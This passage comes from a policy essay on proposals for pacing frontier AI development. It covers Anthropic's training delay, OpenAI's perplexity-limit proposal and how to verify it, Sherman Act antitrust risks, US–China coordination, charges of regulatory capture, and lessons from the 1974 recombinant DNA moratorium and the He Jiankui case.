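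These estimates also assume that the rule covers competing laboratories. If Anthropic alone waits 14 days and a rival is a week behind, the rival can get there first, and the world gains at most a week of delay. A law that covered every American laboratory would remove this problem among them.

### Checking a limit

A limit on perplexity would need a score that is comparable across laboratories. OpenAI's score, the logarithm of perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.7. But David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their per-token average.

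In a constructed example, two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and scores 0.80, while the other splits it into 1,600 and scores 0.65. The second would already be past Pachocki's danger window, although it predicts the passage no better. Dividing by the number of words instead of tokens would fix this, provided everyone used the same text, but Pachocki admits that developers use different test data, according to Mint's *Explained*.

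He also admits that perplexity has a deeper weakness, because it misses progress made after pretraining. Letting a model reason at length makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover judge that a limit would be good but weaker than other ways of pacing, and easy to game. For example, a developer could train a very capable model on text without the letter Z, and it would presumably have a high perplexity on ordinary text and so stay within the limit.

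Anthropic's own delay is no easier to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training starts. Anthropic's investor prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, the writer accepts that there was some delay. The 14-day wait is even harder to verify, because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what qualifies.

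Large training runs are probably the easiest part of AI development to police, since they need huge data centres. Small experiments on better algorithms are much easier to hide, and they would continue during a pretraining delay. An agreement that covered only activity visible to outsiders would miss much of what advances AI.

### Antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to produce less. Safety concerns are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that a defendant cannot argue that competition itself is unreasonable.

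A company that slows down on its own doesn't break antitrust law, and rivals who each notice this and follow are usually safe too. An assurance contract is riskier because each company's promise depends on the others' promises. That condition makes the contract attractive, but it also makes it an agreement, which could be illegal.

Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Altman answered that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both can be right, because the law treats forms of coordination differently. Companies can announce the same evaluators one after another and jointly ask Congress for a rule, but a private agreement to limit how fast each improved its products would invite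 a lawsuit. A statute imposing the limit would avoid that problem, so the proposals depend heavily on the federal government.

### Washington, Beijing and the stock market

On 29 September Trump, who had rejected the calls for a slowdown, and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord recommends embedded evaluators, but no court can enforce it. The only new assurance a company that signed has about its rivals is their public word.

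In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin thinks the companies see their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Investors also make it harder for a company to slow down first. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, when both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion.

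Beijing has rejected pacing, but smaller agreements are still possible. Amodei ranks several by difficulty. He considers a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible, followed by shared testing before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. So far the American government has announced an incident hotline with China for sharing information, which doesn't commit either country to restraint.

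How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown needs to be. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an international deal is therefore probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research first, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is also conditional restraint, but the stronger side pauses first and resumes if the other doesn't follow.

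An agreement on a shorter slowdown could start without China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) and ChinaTalk both argue that domestic US limits would slow Chinese companies too. ChinaTalk adds that the revenue American laboratories lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. If so, the few leading American laboratories would be enough to start a useful contract.

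### Whom the calls serve

Critics say that leading companies ask for rules that protect them from competitors, a practice economists call regulatory capture. In 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering", in UA.News's translation. In October 2026 a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including its position on whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei wrote in his November essay that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed.

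Tabarrok, the economist who proposed paying people who sign a contract that then fails, doubts the charge of capture. He says that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, while the debate about AI is public and the public distrusts the industry.

The charge fits some parts of these plans better than others. Compulsory tests and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, so they favour incumbents. A waiting period for the most capable models does the opposite, because it holds back the leader while others catch up. A cap on perplexity would also stop the leader first, but if it lasted for years, it would prevent anyone from overtaking the leader by building a better base model.

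A call for restraint would not be wrong just because it was self-interested, since an assurance contract works only if signing it is in each party's interest. The people who could lose are those outside the contract, such as customers who pay more or wait longer for a useful medicine. A cartel also restricts output by agreement and harms these people. A safety pact differs because it uses the time in a way outsiders can check and ends when the safety work is done. Both are hard to confirm while companies choose their own dates. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning its delay made headlines, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy them that day.

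### Two attempts by biologists

The pause in recombinant DNA research began in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from cancer-causing and other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The signatories, including Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique the year before, said they would hold back too.

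By Berg's later account, scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, though nobody had the power to enforce it. The Asilomar conference, which about 150 people attended, replaced it with safety precautions graded by risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

The pause was easier to keep than an AI pause would be. It named particular experiments and lasted about seven months, and laboratories gave up little because nobody yet had a product to sell. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first big company to use the technique, until 1976. But the pause did not reach everyone. At about that time the Soviet Union, which had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, was setting up a secret programme to develop them, and that programme went on to use genetic engineering. Scientists who relied on one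 another's publications could see whether their colleagues were complying, but they could not see the Soviet programme.

In 2015 Berg and David Baltimore, who had also signed the 1974 letter, joined other scientists in strongly discouraging anyone from editing the genes of human embryos to produce children. That December the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed until the procedure was safe and there was "broad societal consensus" that it was appropriate. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV.

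The 2015 statements asked for restraint but set up nothing to secure it. No laboratories had signed up, and no body could declare whether society had reached a consensus. Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plan beforehand, and some tried to talk him out of it, but none of them told the public. One person who judged the experiment worthwhile was enough for it to go ahead, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. After the experiment, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

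Training a frontier model is more like recombinant DNA research in 1974, because few organisations can do it and each knows who the others are. Research on better algorithms is more like gene editing, since a small team can do it without others noticing. In both cases, the companies have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did when they agreed to stop, two years before Genentech was founded.
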